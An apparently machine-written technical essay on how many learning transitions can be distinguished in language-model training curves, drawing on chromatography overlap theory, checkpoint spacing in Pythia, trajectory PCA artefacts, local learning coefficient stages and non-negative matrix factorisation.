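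The number of visible changes therefore levels off instead of falling towards zero. But this doesn't help an analyst count transitions, because we should expect about nine or ten visible changes whether there are 26 transitions, 100 or 1,000. With 100 transitions, each peak in the slope contains 11 transitions on average and marks a moment when more midpoints than usual happened to fall close together. A larger model that learns more skills could show no more visible changes than a small one.

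In *Prediction of numbers of singlets, doublets, and triplets in poorly resolved separations* (1999), Davis extends the correction to the numbers of peaks that contain one, two or three components. He lets the smallest gap depend on the saturation, and finds that it also differs between single, double and triple peaks. His predicted numbers agree with simulations at high saturation, but they are averages and can't be used to identify which peaks are single.

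Another approach measures how much of the record is empty. *Prediction by statistical overlap theory of fraction of baseline occupied* (Davis, 2021) shows that, with this measure, the smallest gap stays constant however crowded the separation is and however much the peaks vary in size. The equivalent in training is the share of time with no transition under way. A sigmoid takes 9.2 widths to go from 1% to 99%, or 0.92 on the log clock. If transitions come at random, the share of quiet time is $e^{-0.92m/6.91}$, which is 26% for ten transitions and 3% for 26. An analyst could estimate $m$ from this share in a sparse run with low noise, but a crowded run has almost no quiet time, and a slow drift in the loss would hide it.

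### Ways to fit in more transitions

Chemists can separate more components by recording many channels at once. In gas chromatography–mass spectrometry, the detector measures a whole spectrum at every moment, so components with different spectra can be separated mathematically even when their peaks overlap. Pinkerton, Reaser and colleagues (2017), in *Determining the Probability of Achieving a Successful Quantitative Analysis*, estimated from simulations that one such method works down to a resolution of about 0.3. Resolution is the distance between two peaks divided by four standard deviations of a peak, and two equal Gaussian peaks merge into one maximum at 0.5. If measuring many outputs reduced the smallest separable gap between transitions by the same proportion, $n$ would rise from 26 to 44. Of 26 transitions, about eight would stand alone instead of fewer than four.

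Chemists also send the same mixture through several columns that separate it in different ways. At a saturation of 1, a component has a 14% chance of standing alone on one column and a 52% chance of standing alone on at least one of five, provided the columns are independent. Repeating a training run with different random seeds would help in the same way only if the transitions came at unrelated times in different runs. In the examples from Wang, Yang and colleagues, tokens kept similar learning times across seeds, which suggests the times are related.

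### Training may violate the assumptions

Applying this theory to training is an analogy that assumes transitions come at random times and have equal widths. Chemists have evidence that random placement describes many real mixtures, but no comparable evidence exists for transitions in training.

Biderman and colleagues found that a Poisson process describes very well where memorised sequences occur in the Pythia training data. Their result does not cover when the model's abilities changed, and it applies to ordinary training steps rather than a log scale. If transitions were equally likely at every step, 90% of them would come after step 10,000, which is only the last third of the run on a log scale. Of 26 transitions, about 23 would fall in a stretch with room for nine.

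Dependence between skills would make the timing less random. If a model has to learn one skill before another, the delay between them may keep the two transitions apart. At the extreme, perfectly even spacing would keep up to 26 transitions visible in the example, but a 27th would make them all merge. Moderate regularity reduces merging at low saturation but increases it as saturation approaches 1.

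In the quantization model, skills are learned in a fixed order, without randomness. With $\alpha=0.4$, the time needed to learn skill $k$ is proportional to $k^{1.4}$, so the gap between skills $k$ and $k+1$ in log time is $1.4\ln(1+1/k)$. This gap is 0.31 between the fourth and fifth skills, 0.255 between the fifth and sixth, and smaller for every later pair. If the network learned the first skill at step 100, it would learn about 139 skills by step 100,000, but only the first four would be separable from their neighbors.

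Unlike ordering, shared causes bring transitions together. The three subcircuits that Singh and colleagues identified produce a single drop in the loss when they interact. On a larger scale, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) reports that abilities tended to develop after the same number of training tokens across the tasks and Pythia models it studied.

*Evolution of Statistical Models of Overlap* gives a version of the formula for uneven timing, which it credits to Davis. If $\lambda(x)$ is the density of transitions at time $x$, the expected number of visible changes is

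$$p=\int\lambda(x)\,e^{-\lambda(x)x_0}\,dx.$$

If 20 of the 26 transitions come between steps 1,000 and 10,000 and the other six are spread over the rest of the run, the simple formula gives 2.0 visible changes in the crowded part and 4.3 in the rest, for a total of 6.3 instead of 9.7. It probably underestimates the number in the crowded part, for the reason Davis gave, but the 20 transitions would still be almost impossible to tell apart by eye.

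Equal widths are easier to defend, at least when training time is measured on a log scale. In the deep linear network with three modes, the widths in steps differ by a factor of four, but the ratio of width to midpoint is between 0.12 and 0.14 for all three. Unequal heights are a more serious problem. If the heights in every neighbouring pair differed by a factor of four, the smallest gap would be 4.6 widths and only 15 transitions would fit into the run.

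Early researchers hoped to use the theory routinely to estimate the number of components in a mixture. This mostly hasn't worked, because the answer depends on the distribution of gaps, which is usually unknown. Analysts of training runs know even less about that distribution. They can use the theory to judge how much merging to expect from a given number of transitions, but shouldn't use it to calculate the number of transitions from the number of visible changes.

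### Checkpoint spacing

The calculation so far assumes that the training curve is known at every moment, but checkpoints may be further apart than the smallest gap between transitions. Chemists have a similar problem when they collect the output of one chromatography column at intervals and pass it to a second. According to *Optimizing separations in online comprehensive two‐dimensional liquid chromatography*, collecting it too rarely broadens the peaks, so fewer of them fit.

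Pythia's public checkpoints follow a doubling schedule up to step 512 and then come every 1,000 steps, so their spacing varies greatly on a log scale of training steps. The early checkpoints were missing from the original release, and EleutherAI's *Pythia-70M* model card lists their addition among the changes made when the developers retrained the suite.

| Neighbouring checkpoints (steps) | Spacing in log time | Intervals per smallest gap of 0.263 |
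|---|---|---|
| 256 and 512 | 0.69 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 and 2,000 | 0.69 | 0.4 |
| 2,000 and 3,000 | 0.41 | 0.6 |
| 3,000 and 4,000 | 0.29 | 0.9 |
| 4,000 and 5,000 | 0.22 | 1.2 |
| 8,000 and 9,000 | 0.12 | 2.2 |
| 100,000 and 101,000 | 0.010 | 26 |

Before step 4,000, two transitions separated by the smallest gap can both fall between neighbouring checkpoints and appear in the data as a single change. On a log scale, steps 100 to 4,000 make up 53% of the range from step 100 to step 100,000, and induction heads form during this period.

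Between steps 4,000 and 8,000, at least one checkpoint falls between the two midpoints, but this is often not enough to show two peaks in the slope. Two peaks require a steep interval, a less steep one and another steep one, so neighbouring peaks must be at least two intervals apart. From step 8,000 onwards, two intervals fit into the smallest gap between midpoints. Under this rule, about five transitions fit before step 8,000 instead of 17, and about 15 fit into the whole run instead of 26.

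Separating transitions closer than 2.63 widths requires a fit, and the noise levels calculated for such fits assumed ten checkpoints per width. For a log width of 0.1, Pythia's checkpoints are not that dense until about step 100,000.

Other public data from the Pythia runs do little to fill the early gap. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) lists 27 or 28 official evaluation records for each of four Pythia models, so published benchmark scores cover far fewer points than the 154 checkpoints. It also uses public training logs, but the log for the 1-billion-parameter model has no data from steps 0 to 2,000. Training-loss logs also can't replace checkpoints, because an analyst can't use them to take new measurements of the model.

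The placement of checkpoints is a bigger problem than their number. Pythia has 103 checkpoints between steps 100 and 100,000. If they were spread evenly in log time, they would be 0.07 apart, close enough to show two peaks anywhere in the run. Biderman and colleagues released tools that reproduce the exact order of the training data, so researchers could retrain a model over the first 8,000 steps, less than 6% of the run. Saving 34 checkpoints evenly spaced in log time between steps 100 and 8,000 would reduce the spacing there to half the smallest gap.

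## What do principal components of model outputs reveal, and what do they invent?

A loss curve gives one number per checkpoint, but each checkpoint also produces an output for every input. Trajectory PCA, also called essential dynamics after a method for studying protein motion, condenses thousands of these outputs into a few curves. Olsson and colleagues brought the method to transformers with up to 13 billion parameters. *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of their paper on loss landscape degeneracy, then used it to look for boundaries between stages of training.

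The procedure has four steps.

1. Run every checkpoint on the same fixed inputs and stack all of a checkpoint's outputs into one long vector. For a language model with a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens, 1,000 positions in a text give a vector with 5 million entries.
2. Subtract from each entry its average over all checkpoints.
3. Use principal-component analysis (PCA) to find the direction in which the vectors vary most across checkpoints, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. A checkpoint's position along the $k$-th direction is its score on component $k$.
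4. Smooth each score over time, plot the scores against each other in pairs, and look for places where the curve turns.

Suppose a model goes through two transitions of equal size and width, with midpoints at steps 3,000 and 4,000. They affect different outputs, so their loadings are at right angles. If the checkpoints are evenly spaced and extend as far before the first midpoint as after the second, the first component is the sum of the two loadings and the second component is their difference. The score on the first component rises throughout. The score on the second component rises during the first transition, peaks at step 3,500 and falls during the second transition. This peak is halfway between the two midpoints, and it stays there however much the transitions overlap.

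PCA finds the directions of greatest variance, though, and rotating them leaves the fit unchanged. A component therefore usually mixes several transitions, and neither of these two is a loading.

### Vertices, cusps and forms

Because smoothing can create a turn in a single plot, Hoogland and colleagues rely only on features that appear in several plots. They plot the top three components in pairs, which gives three plots. At each point on a curve, they draw the osculating circle, the circle that fits the curve best there. A point where many neighbouring circles nearly coincide is called a vertex, and near it the curve behaves as if it were orbiting the circles' common centre.

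The parabola $(t,\,1-t^2)$ has a vertex at $t=0$, where the osculating circle has radius ½ and centre (0, ½). The squared distance from that centre is $t^2+(\tfrac12-t^2)^2=\tfrac14+t^4$, which hardly changes near the vertex. A cusp is the limiting case in which the circle shrinks to a point. A point moving along the curve stops at the cusp and may leave in a new direction.

A form is a moment when all three plots have a vertex or a cusp and the three centres are projections of the same point in three-dimensional space. That point corresponds to a full set of model outputs, so researchers can check which predictions it makes more likely.

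### Stages from plateaus in the LLC

Hoogland and colleagues took their stage boundaries from the LLC and used the forms as a separate check. The LLC is lower where the loss landscape is more degenerate. If the loss near a minimum is $w_1^2+w_2^2+w_3^2$, each direction contributes ½ and the LLC is 3/2. Replacing $w_3^2$ with the flatter $w_3^4$ reduces that direction's contribution to ¼, and removing the term reduces it to zero.

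To estimate the LLC at a checkpoint $w^*$, the researchers take many small, noisy gradient steps while a penalty keeps the parameters close to $w^*$. They then compare the average loss along the way with the loss at the checkpoint:

$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\left(\overline{\ell(w)}-\ell(w^*)\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of training samples and $\beta$ is a constant, set to $1/\log n$ in the original estimator. The theory behind the formula applies only at a minimum of the loss, and most checkpoints are not at one. The researchers acknowledge that their method goes beyond what the theory justifies.

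They applied it to their two-layer language model and to a transformer with about 50,000 parameters that learns linear regression. Each input to the regression model is a sequence of example pairs $(x,y)$ generated by a hidden linear rule plus noise, and the model has to predict the next $y$. The table shows what changed in each stage.

| Stage | Last step | Change in loss | Change in LLC | Form (step) |
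|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language 1 | 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | none |
| Language 2 | 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | 7,000 |
| Language 3 | 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | none |
| Language 4 | 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | 17,700 |
| Language 5 | 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | none |
| Regression 1 | 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | 2,500 |
| Regression 2 | 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | 34,500 |
| Regression 3 | 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | 106,100 |
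| Regression 4 | 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | 168,900 |
| Regression 5 | 500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | none |

In the first stage, the regression model learned to predict zero, the best guess without using the examples. In the second, it learned to use them. In the third and fourth stages, it improved on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones, while many of the weights that rescale its internal activations fell to zero. The loss changed by only 0.12 over those two stages, but the local learning coefficient (LLC) fell by 56.

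### What a plateau can and cannot separate

A boundary is easy to place where the LLC switches between rising and falling, because its slope passes through zero. This applies to four of the eight boundaries in the table. At the other four, the LLC moves in the same direction before and after, so the slope only shrinks in size. For these, Hoogland and colleagues require the size of the slope to have a local minimum below a chosen tolerance.

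This rule can separate two transitions that both raise the LLC only if they barely overlap. If the LLC rises in two equal sigmoids less than 2.63 widths apart in log time, its slope has only one peak, so the rule finds no boundary at any tolerance. At six widths, the slope halfway between the midpoints is still 36% of its peak. It falls to 5% only at about ten widths, when the first transition is 99% complete at the halfway point and the second has just begun. A transition that raises the LLC can also cancel a simultaneous one that lowers it, so that neither is visible.

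When the researchers relaxed the tolerance for the regression model, they found four more candidate boundaries, at steps 7,500, 23,000, 80,000 and 220,000, which would make nine stages instead of five.

The training stages of different models do not correspond one to one. A one-layer language model finished learning common word pairs and began to use token positions at step 900, the same step as the two-layer model. But this was the one-layer model's second stage boundary. The first came at step 400, when its LLC started to fall.

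There is better evidence that plateaus are reproducible. In five regression runs with different random seeds, the boundaries moved slightly but kept their order. The LLC also detects changes that simpler measures miss. For example, the curvature of the loss revealed only two of the regression model's four boundaries.

### How well do the forms match?

The language model's two forms come 8% and 4% later than the nearest LLC boundaries. If forms occurred at random on a log scale between steps 100 and 50,000, each would have about a 10% chance of being within 8% of one of the four boundaries, and both would have about a 1% chance. This calculation overstates the evidence for the forms, because it uses a window chosen after seeing the result and ignores any tendency of PCA to put turning points in particular places.

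The regression model's forms match the boundaries less well. Of the four, two come about 15% before a boundary, one comes at two and a half times the step of the boundary it is supposed to support, and one falls in the middle of the fourth stage. On the same assumption of random timing, there is about a 12% chance that at least two of the four would fall as close to a boundary as the first two do. The language model's first and third boundaries have no matching form. The tabulated forms come from one run of each model, so the agreement between seeds is evidence for the plateaus but not for the forms.

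The content of the forms is more persuasive. In the language model's first form, the largest entries favour ending the current word and starting a new one. Hoogland and colleagues summarise this as a heuristic of keeping words short. But the first principal component alone also favours new words, so the first form adds little to it. In the second form, many of the largest entries are at positions where the text repeats an earlier sequence, which fits the stage in which induction heads formed.

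The definition of a form also requires all three scores to be stationary at an exact form. Let $s_k(t)$ be the squared difference between score $k$ and the form's $k$-th coordinate. A vertex in every plot means that $s_1+s_2$, $s_1+s_3$ and $s_2+s_3$ are all constant around that moment, up to third order in time. Adding the first two sums and subtracting the third shows that $s_1$ must be constant too, as must $s_2$ and $s_3$ by the same argument. If a score is moving as it passes the form's coordinate, its squared difference grows quadratically, which breaks this condition.

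Hoogland and colleagues checked a weaker condition, that each score either has a turning point or equals the form's coordinate. For the scores with no turning point nearby, they compared the two values. In the language model, the pairs were 109 and 99, −31 and −21, and 33 and 33. In the regression model, they were 45 and 45, 64 and 61, and 68 and 63. The values are fairly close, but these scores were still changing, so the forms are only approximate.

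An appendix to the paper gives a looser definition, which requires the three-dimensional curve to stay at a constant distance from some fixed point up to third order. This amounts to three linear equations for the fixed point's three unknown coordinates, so almost every point on a smooth three-dimensional curve meets the requirement, and the definition can't be used to single out a milestone.

In the later version of the paper, Hoogland and colleagues use only the LLC to set the stage boundaries, and their four-step method does not include essential dynamics. They also cite work on the difficulty of studying neural networks with dimensionality reduction.

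### Principal components of a random walk

In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) studied what PCA finds in a trajectory with no structure, in which every step is a random vector independent of the others.

PCA depends only on the dot products between the positions. The positions after $i$ and $j$ steps have the first $\min(i,j)$ steps in common. In a space with far more dimensions than steps, random steps are nearly at right angles, so the dot product of the two positions is simply the number of steps they share. Nearly every long random walk therefore has the same dot products and the same scores. For a walk of $n$ steps, the score on component $k$ and its share of the total variance are approximately

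$$\text{score}_k(t)\propto\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi kt}{n}\right),\qquad \text{share}_k=\frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}.$$

The first three components explain 0.61, 0.15 and 0.07 of the variance. The second score has one turning point, halfway through the walk, and the third has two, at one third and two thirds. Plotting the second score against the first gives a parabola with its vertex in the middle. In a simulation of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, the curves matched these formulas almost exactly.

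The result holds for many kinds of random step. Adding momentum, as many optimisers do, leaves each component's share of the variance unchanged in a long walk. A steady drift adds variance to the first component, and the other components still behave like those of a random walk. A walk pulled towards a minimum looks like a free random walk until it reaches a certain distance, and then wanders at that distance indefinitely.

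Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared these predictions with the parameters of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network with about 25 million parameters. The variance shares resembled those of a random walk with drift. This is not direct evidence about a language model's outputs, which can change a great deal when its parameters change little.

### What the matching shares imply

Hoogland and colleagues report that the first three principal components of the language model's outputs account for 56%, 15% and 7% of the variance, very close to the shares for a random walk. Independent fluctuations at each checkpoint could explain the small gap in the first share. If they made up 8% of the variance, a random walk would have shares of 56%, 14% and 6%. The three components' combined 78% is therefore no evidence that training follows a few simple paths.

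But the match does not show that training is a random walk either. Suppose a model goes through real transitions one at a time, all of equal size and with loadings at right angles. Any two checkpoints then have in common the transitions completed by the earlier one, just as two positions in a random walk have in common the steps up to the earlier one. The table gives the shares for such a model, assuming equal numbers of checkpoints before, between and after the transitions.

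| Trajectory | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 real transitions | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 5 real transitions | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| 10 real transitions | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Long random walk | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Language model | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Regression model | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

This measure barely distinguishes ten real transitions from a random walk. The turning points don't show how many transitions there are either. Ten transitions have nine gaps between them, but the second score turns only in the fifth gap, and the third score only in the third and seventh. An analyst who counted turning points in the first three components would find three events whether there were ten transitions, twenty, or none.

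The same problem occurs in other fields. *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (Shinn, 2023) showed that PCA produces oscillating components from data that do not oscillate, if the data are smooth or if many channels follow the same curve with different delays. Token losses have both properties, since Wang, Yang and colleagues found that they fall along similar curves at different times. Shinn also found that ordinary cross-validation does not detect these phantom oscillations. In *Spurious Factor Analysis* (2021), the economists Onatski and Wang proved a related result for economic series that wander without any common cause. A few components account for almost all the variation, and the standard criteria for choosing the number of factors wrongly indicate that a few factors exist.

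Hoogland and colleagues knew of this problem and treat cosine-shaped scores as the null hypothesis. They note that the scores in their two models look like cosines only during some stages. They compared these scores with a simulated random walk of 5,000 equal steps. But real training takes larger steps early on, and a random walk with shrinking steps also departs from pure cosines, so the comparison doesn't rule out a random walk.

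### The developmental clock

Daniel Murfet, a co-author of the Hoogland papers, has defended trajectory PCA with the idea of a "developmental clock". The components may be as generic as those of a random walk, but PCA may still align their turning points with real development. He offers this as a conjecture, only partly proved.

One simple case shows how it could work. Suppose the changes at different times are at right angles, as in a random walk, but happen at a varying speed. Let $s$ be the total squared change so far, and let $\rho(s)$ be the number of checkpoints per unit of $s$. Then the score $\varphi$ on a component with variance $\lambda$ (in suitable units) satisfies

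$$\varphi''(s)=-\frac{\rho(s)}{\lambda}\,\varphi(s).$$

When the model changes quickly, there are few checkpoints per unit of change, so $\rho$ is small and the score is nearly a straight line in $s$. During a pause, many checkpoints have almost the same $s$, so $\rho$ is large and the score bends sharply. A score has to bend to change direction, so if the pauses are long enough, its turning points fall in them. This is why all the turning points in the example with ten transitions fell in real gaps.

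The equation also implies that the $k$-th score always has exactly $k-1$ turning points, whatever happened in training. An analyst can therefore use turning points to help locate pauses they already have reason to expect, but not to count how many pauses occurred.

The times also depend on the checkpoint schedule, which affects $\rho$. In a random walk of constant speed with evenly spaced checkpoints, the second score turns halfway through. If the analyst instead saves half of the checkpoints in the first tenth of the same walk and spreads the rest evenly, it turns 40% of the way through.

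### Comparing trajectories with known solutions

A turning point is more informative if the analyst knows what the model is moving towards. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, designed an experiment in which the analyst can know this. They trained 24 regression transformers with about 2.65 million parameters each. All started from the same parameters but differed in task diversity, which is the number of different linear rules in the training data. Task diversity ranged from one to 32,768, with one further model that was trained on a new rule in every sequence.

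Two solutions to this problem are known exactly. Ridge regression estimates the rule from the examples alone, so it also works on rules the model has never seen. The memorising solution compares the examples with every rule in the training set and averages those rules, weighting each by how well it fits. It is more accurate than ridge regression on the training rules but less accurate on new ones.

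The researchers ran every checkpoint of every model on the same 512 sequences, which gave 8,192 predictions per checkpoint. They then applied PCA to the predictions from all the models together, a method they call joint trajectory PCA. They left the ridge regression and memorisation solutions out of the PCA and added them to the plot afterwards, but the second component still corresponded closely to the difference between the two.

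Models trained on few rules went straight to the memorising solution, while those trained on 362 or more went to ridge regression and stayed there. Models trained on 16 to 128 rules first approached ridge regression and then turned towards memorisation, and the detour grew with the number of rules. In these same models, the loss on new rules, which can be computed without PCA, fell and then rose again. It was lowest at step 2,570 with 16 rules and at step 14,700 with 128, close to the turning points in the second score.

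Carroll and colleagues say they interpret the turns as meaningful only because the loss on new rules confirms them. The differences between models are also hard to explain as an artefact of PCA, because all the models had the same checkpoint schedule. The first component is less informative. It follows each model's loss on the test sequences, and the researchers interpret it as a measure of training progress.

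The two components account for only 27.5% of the variance, so models that look close together in the plot may differ considerably in other directions. That share is still higher than the roughly 7% that chance would produce for 24 unrelated random walks with the same starting point and evenly spaced checkpoints. As a check that didn't depend on PCA, the researchers also measured the distance from each model's full set of predictions to both solutions. When they repeated the PCA with checkpoints spaced evenly in ordinary time instead of log time, the curves changed substantially, as expected from the clock equation.

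This design can identify a change from one known solution to another, but it doesn't count the transitions between them. Researchers have no comparable list of exact solutions for ordinary text.

### Tests with surrogate data

The published study does not test whether the forms in the language model are more than artefacts. An analyst could do this by generating surrogate trajectories that have the same step sizes and checkpoint schedule but no transitions. One way is to take the change in the output vector between each pair of consecutive checkpoints, multiply it by +1 or −1 at random, and add the changes up again. If training has a steady drift, the analyst should subtract the average change first and restore it afterwards. Repeating the full analysis on several hundred surrogates, including the smoothing and the search for forms, would show how often forms appear as close to the LLC boundaries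 as the real ones.

Turning points that agree across training runs with different seeds may still be artefacts, because random walks recorded on the same schedule also share turning points. Shortening the record is a more useful test. If the analyst discards the second half of an evenly sampled random walk and repeats the PCA, the turning point of the second score moves from the middle of the original record to a quarter of the way through it. A turning point that stays at the same training step, however the analyst shortens or thins the record, probably marks a real pause. A turning point that moves is inconclusive, because when there are many real transitions it can jump from one gap between them to another.

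Onatski and Wang recommend repeating the analysis on the changes between neighbouring observations, which suits transitions particularly well. If several checkpoints fall within one transition, the successive changes all point along the same loading, and PCA of the changes gives a component that is active only during that period. In a random walk, successive changes are unrelated, so no component stands out. Independent fluctuations at each checkpoint would give successive changes a correlation of −0.5, because both changes include the checkpoint between them, with opposite signs. Such fluctuations can therefore hide a transition but not produce a false one.

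This test works only if the checkpoints are closer together than the transition is long. When a whole transition falls between two neighbouring checkpoints, it contributes a single change, and a series of such changes in unrelated directions has the same dot products as a random walk. PCA then can't distinguish the two, however many outputs the analyst records.

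## When do many outputs separate transitions that overlap in time?

Measuring many outputs can separate transitions that no fit to a single curve could tell apart. Suppose two sigmoid transitions of equal width have midpoints one width apart. The earlier transition lowers the loss on word pairs by 0.8 nats and the loss on repeated text by 0.2 nats, and the later one does the reverse, so each loss falls by one nat in total. The two losses would follow the same curve if there were only one transition, but here they differ by up to 0.15 nats. That is ten times the noise in their difference if each loss has noise of 0.01 nats. In a single curve, two equal transitions this close differ from one wider sigmoid by only about 0.002 nats.

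This comparison doesn't depend on the shape of a transition, but the outputs need a common scale on which the effects of transitions add up. If one output is an accuracy and another a probability, a single transition can produce two different curves.

### Two descriptions of the same data

Let $Y$ be a matrix with one row per output and one column per checkpoint, after subtracting each output's baseline. The sum-of-sigmoids model becomes

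$$Y=AF+E,$$

where column $k$ of $A$ is the loading of transition $k$, row $k$ of $F$ is its time profile, and $E$ is the noise. If the loadings are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others) and so are the time profiles, the noise-free matrix has rank $K$. An analyst with good enough data can then read the number of transitions from the rank.

The rank doesn't determine the transitions themselves. For any invertible $K\times K$ matrix $T$,

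$$AF=(AT)(T^{-1}F),$$

so the loadings $AT$ and time profiles $T^{-1}F$ fit the data equally well. The next table shows invented data with rounded time profiles. The entries are falls in loss since the first checkpoint, in nats, so a positive loading means an improvement.

| Output | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word pairs | 0 | 0.42 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Repeated text | 0 | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
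| Names | 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The third row is the average of the other two, so the rank is 2. Both of the following descriptions fit the data exactly.

| | True: Early | True: Late | Alternative: Early | Alternative: Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress at checkpoints 1 to 5 | 0, 0.5, 0.9, 1, 1 | 0, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9, 1 | 0, 0.5, 0.9, 1, 1 | 0, 0.18, 0.58, 0.92, 1 |
| Loading: word pairs | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
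| Loading: repeated text | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| Loading: names | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.625 |

For word pairs at checkpoint 3, the true description gives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, and the alternative gives 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.58 = 0.82. The matrix that connects them is

$$T=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\-0.25&1.25\end{pmatrix},\qquad T^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

In the true description, Early causes a fifth of the improvement on repeated text, but in the alternative it causes none.

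Chemists have the same problem when they record the spectrum of a reacting mixture over time. The spectra of the pure substances correspond to the loadings, and their concentrations correspond to the time profiles. Chemists call the freedom to choose $T$ rotational ambiguity, although $T$ need not be a rotation. *EB-gMCR* (2025) points out that the ambiguity remains even when the analyst knows the correct rank.

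### Assuming a sigmoid shape

If the transitions are logistic sigmoids that differ in midpoint or width, they can be identified even from a single curve. Assuming this shape also removes the rotational ambiguity, because a weighted sum of two or more of these sigmoids is never another sigmoid. The only matrices $T$ that turn sigmoids into sigmoids are therefore those that relabel the transitions.

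Having many outputs also makes the search easier. If the loadings are linearly independent, the rows of $Y$ span a $K$-dimensional space that contains the $K$ true sigmoids and no others. The analyst can then test each candidate pair of midpoint and width separately by measuring how far its sigmoid is from this space, instead of fitting all $K$ transitions together.

As with a single curve, the result is only as reliable as the assumed shape, and assuming a shape for only part of the data may not be enough to give a single solution. *Study of Chemical Intermediates by Means of ATR-IR Spectroscopy* combined an explicit reaction model with looser constraints and still found a range of possible solutions.

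### Assuming that nothing is negative

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) assumes nothing about shape and requires only that every entry of both factors be zero or positive. This limits its use on training data, because a transition can make some predictions worse, as the induction-head change did for "Potter". Reversing an output's sign solves this if every transition makes that output worse, but not if some transitions improve it and others harm it.

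*Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Gillis and Rajkó, 2022) reviews the conditions for a unique factorisation. One necessary condition is that no time profile is non-zero everywhere another is. Sigmoids violate this condition because a completed transition stays at 1, so an early transition is non-zero whenever a later one is. The analyst should therefore factorise the changes between neighbouring checkpoints, which return to zero when a transition ends.

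In the example, any time profile that ends at 1 and fits the data has the form $\lambda\times\text{Early}+(1-\lambda)\times\text{Late}$. The value of $\lambda$ is 0.8 for the word-pair curve, 0.5 for names and 0.2 for repeated text. For all loadings to be non-negative, one of the two time profiles must have $\lambda\ge0.8$ and the other $\lambda\le0.2$. For all changes between checkpoints to be non-negative, $\lambda$ must be between −0.25 and 1. The profile for Early could therefore have any $\lambda$ from 0.8 to 1, and the profile for Late any $\lambda$ from −0.25 to 0.2. Early's share of the improvement on repeated text could be anything from 0 to 43%, even though the data contain no noise.

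For two transitions, the answer is unique exactly when the outputs cover the whole range that the changes allow. Here the outputs cover 0.2 to 0.8 and the changes allow −0.25 to 1, so the answer is not unique. The two ranges can match only if one output is affected only by Early, another is affected only by Late, and there is one interval in which only Early is moving and another in which only Late is moving.

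With three or more transitions, the separation is unique if every transition has both an output and an interval to itself. Gillis and Rajkó consider this condition too strong for most data sets. The separation is also unique if both factors are "sufficiently scattered", a weaker condition that requires the rows of each factor to be spread widely enough. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (2018) explains that none of these rows has to be specific to one transition. But checking the weaker condition is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently for large problems.

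Gillis and Rajkó also prove a condition for recovering a single transition's time profile. The transition must have an output that no other transition affects, and in the intervals when it is inactive, the changes due to the other $K-1$ transitions must have rank $K-1$. In their example, three transitions each have such an output, and the first transition is inactive in only one of four intervals. A second factorisation then splits the first output between two transitions. Adding a fifth interval, in which the first transition is also inactive and the other two change in a different proportion, makes the first transition's time profile unique.

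### Outputs that only one transition affects

The analyst can instead assume that each transition has at least one "pure" output, which reflects only that transition. If the loadings are non-negative and the time profiles are linearly independent, this assumption is enough to make the answer unique. When all the curves are scaled to end at 1, every mixed output is a weighted average of the pure ones, so the pure outputs are the curves that can't be formed by averaging different curves. According to *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025), the idea comes from the analysis of images recorded at many wavelengths, where it means that each material has at least one pixel containing only that material.

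The data can't confirm the assumption, because every data set has extreme curves whether or not they are pure. In the example, the most extreme curve on Late's side is repeated text. An analyst who assumed that only Late affected it would arrive at the alternative description, which is wrong. The assumption is safest for test inputs designed to need a single skill, and doubtful for ordinary text, in which Michaud and colleagues judged most tokens to be polygenic.

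### Periods when only some transitions are active

In 1995 the chemist Rolf Manne published three resolution theorems about what an analyst can calculate from knowing when each component is present. They don't require loadings to be positive. A component's window is the period in which it is present, and for training data this means the period in which a transition is changing the outputs. In these terms, the theorems say:

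1. An analyst can calculate a transition's time profile if every transition that overlaps it is also active at some time outside its window.
2. An analyst can calculate a transition's loading if, for every transition that overlaps it, its window contains a period when that other transition is inactive.
3. If the analyst knows only the windows, these conditions are necessary as well as sufficient.

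The periods must also contain enough different mixtures to determine the loadings of the transitions active in them.

Suppose transition A is active from step 10,000 to 40,000, B from 20,000 to 60,000 and C from 30,000 to 70,000. B is never active alone, but the analyst can estimate A's loading from the changes before step 20,000 and C's from the changes after step 60,000, and then find a combination of outputs to which neither A nor C contributes. That combination follows B's time profile. The changes between steps 20,000 and 30,000 lie in the plane spanned by the loadings of A and B, and the changes between steps 40,000 and 60,000 lie in the plane spanned by those of B and C. If the three loadings are linearly independent, the two planes meet in a line that gives B's loading.

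Manne, Shen and Liang (1999) applied the second calculation in *Subwindow factor analysis* to four overlapping substances whose combined signal had only two clear peaks. For each of the two middle substances, the estimates from the left and right periods had a similarity above 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. The next most similar pair of directions scored only 0.39 for one substance and 0.20 for the other, so each pair of periods had just one component in common. This group of peaks alone covered 370 time points, more than twice the number of checkpoints in Pythia's whole run.

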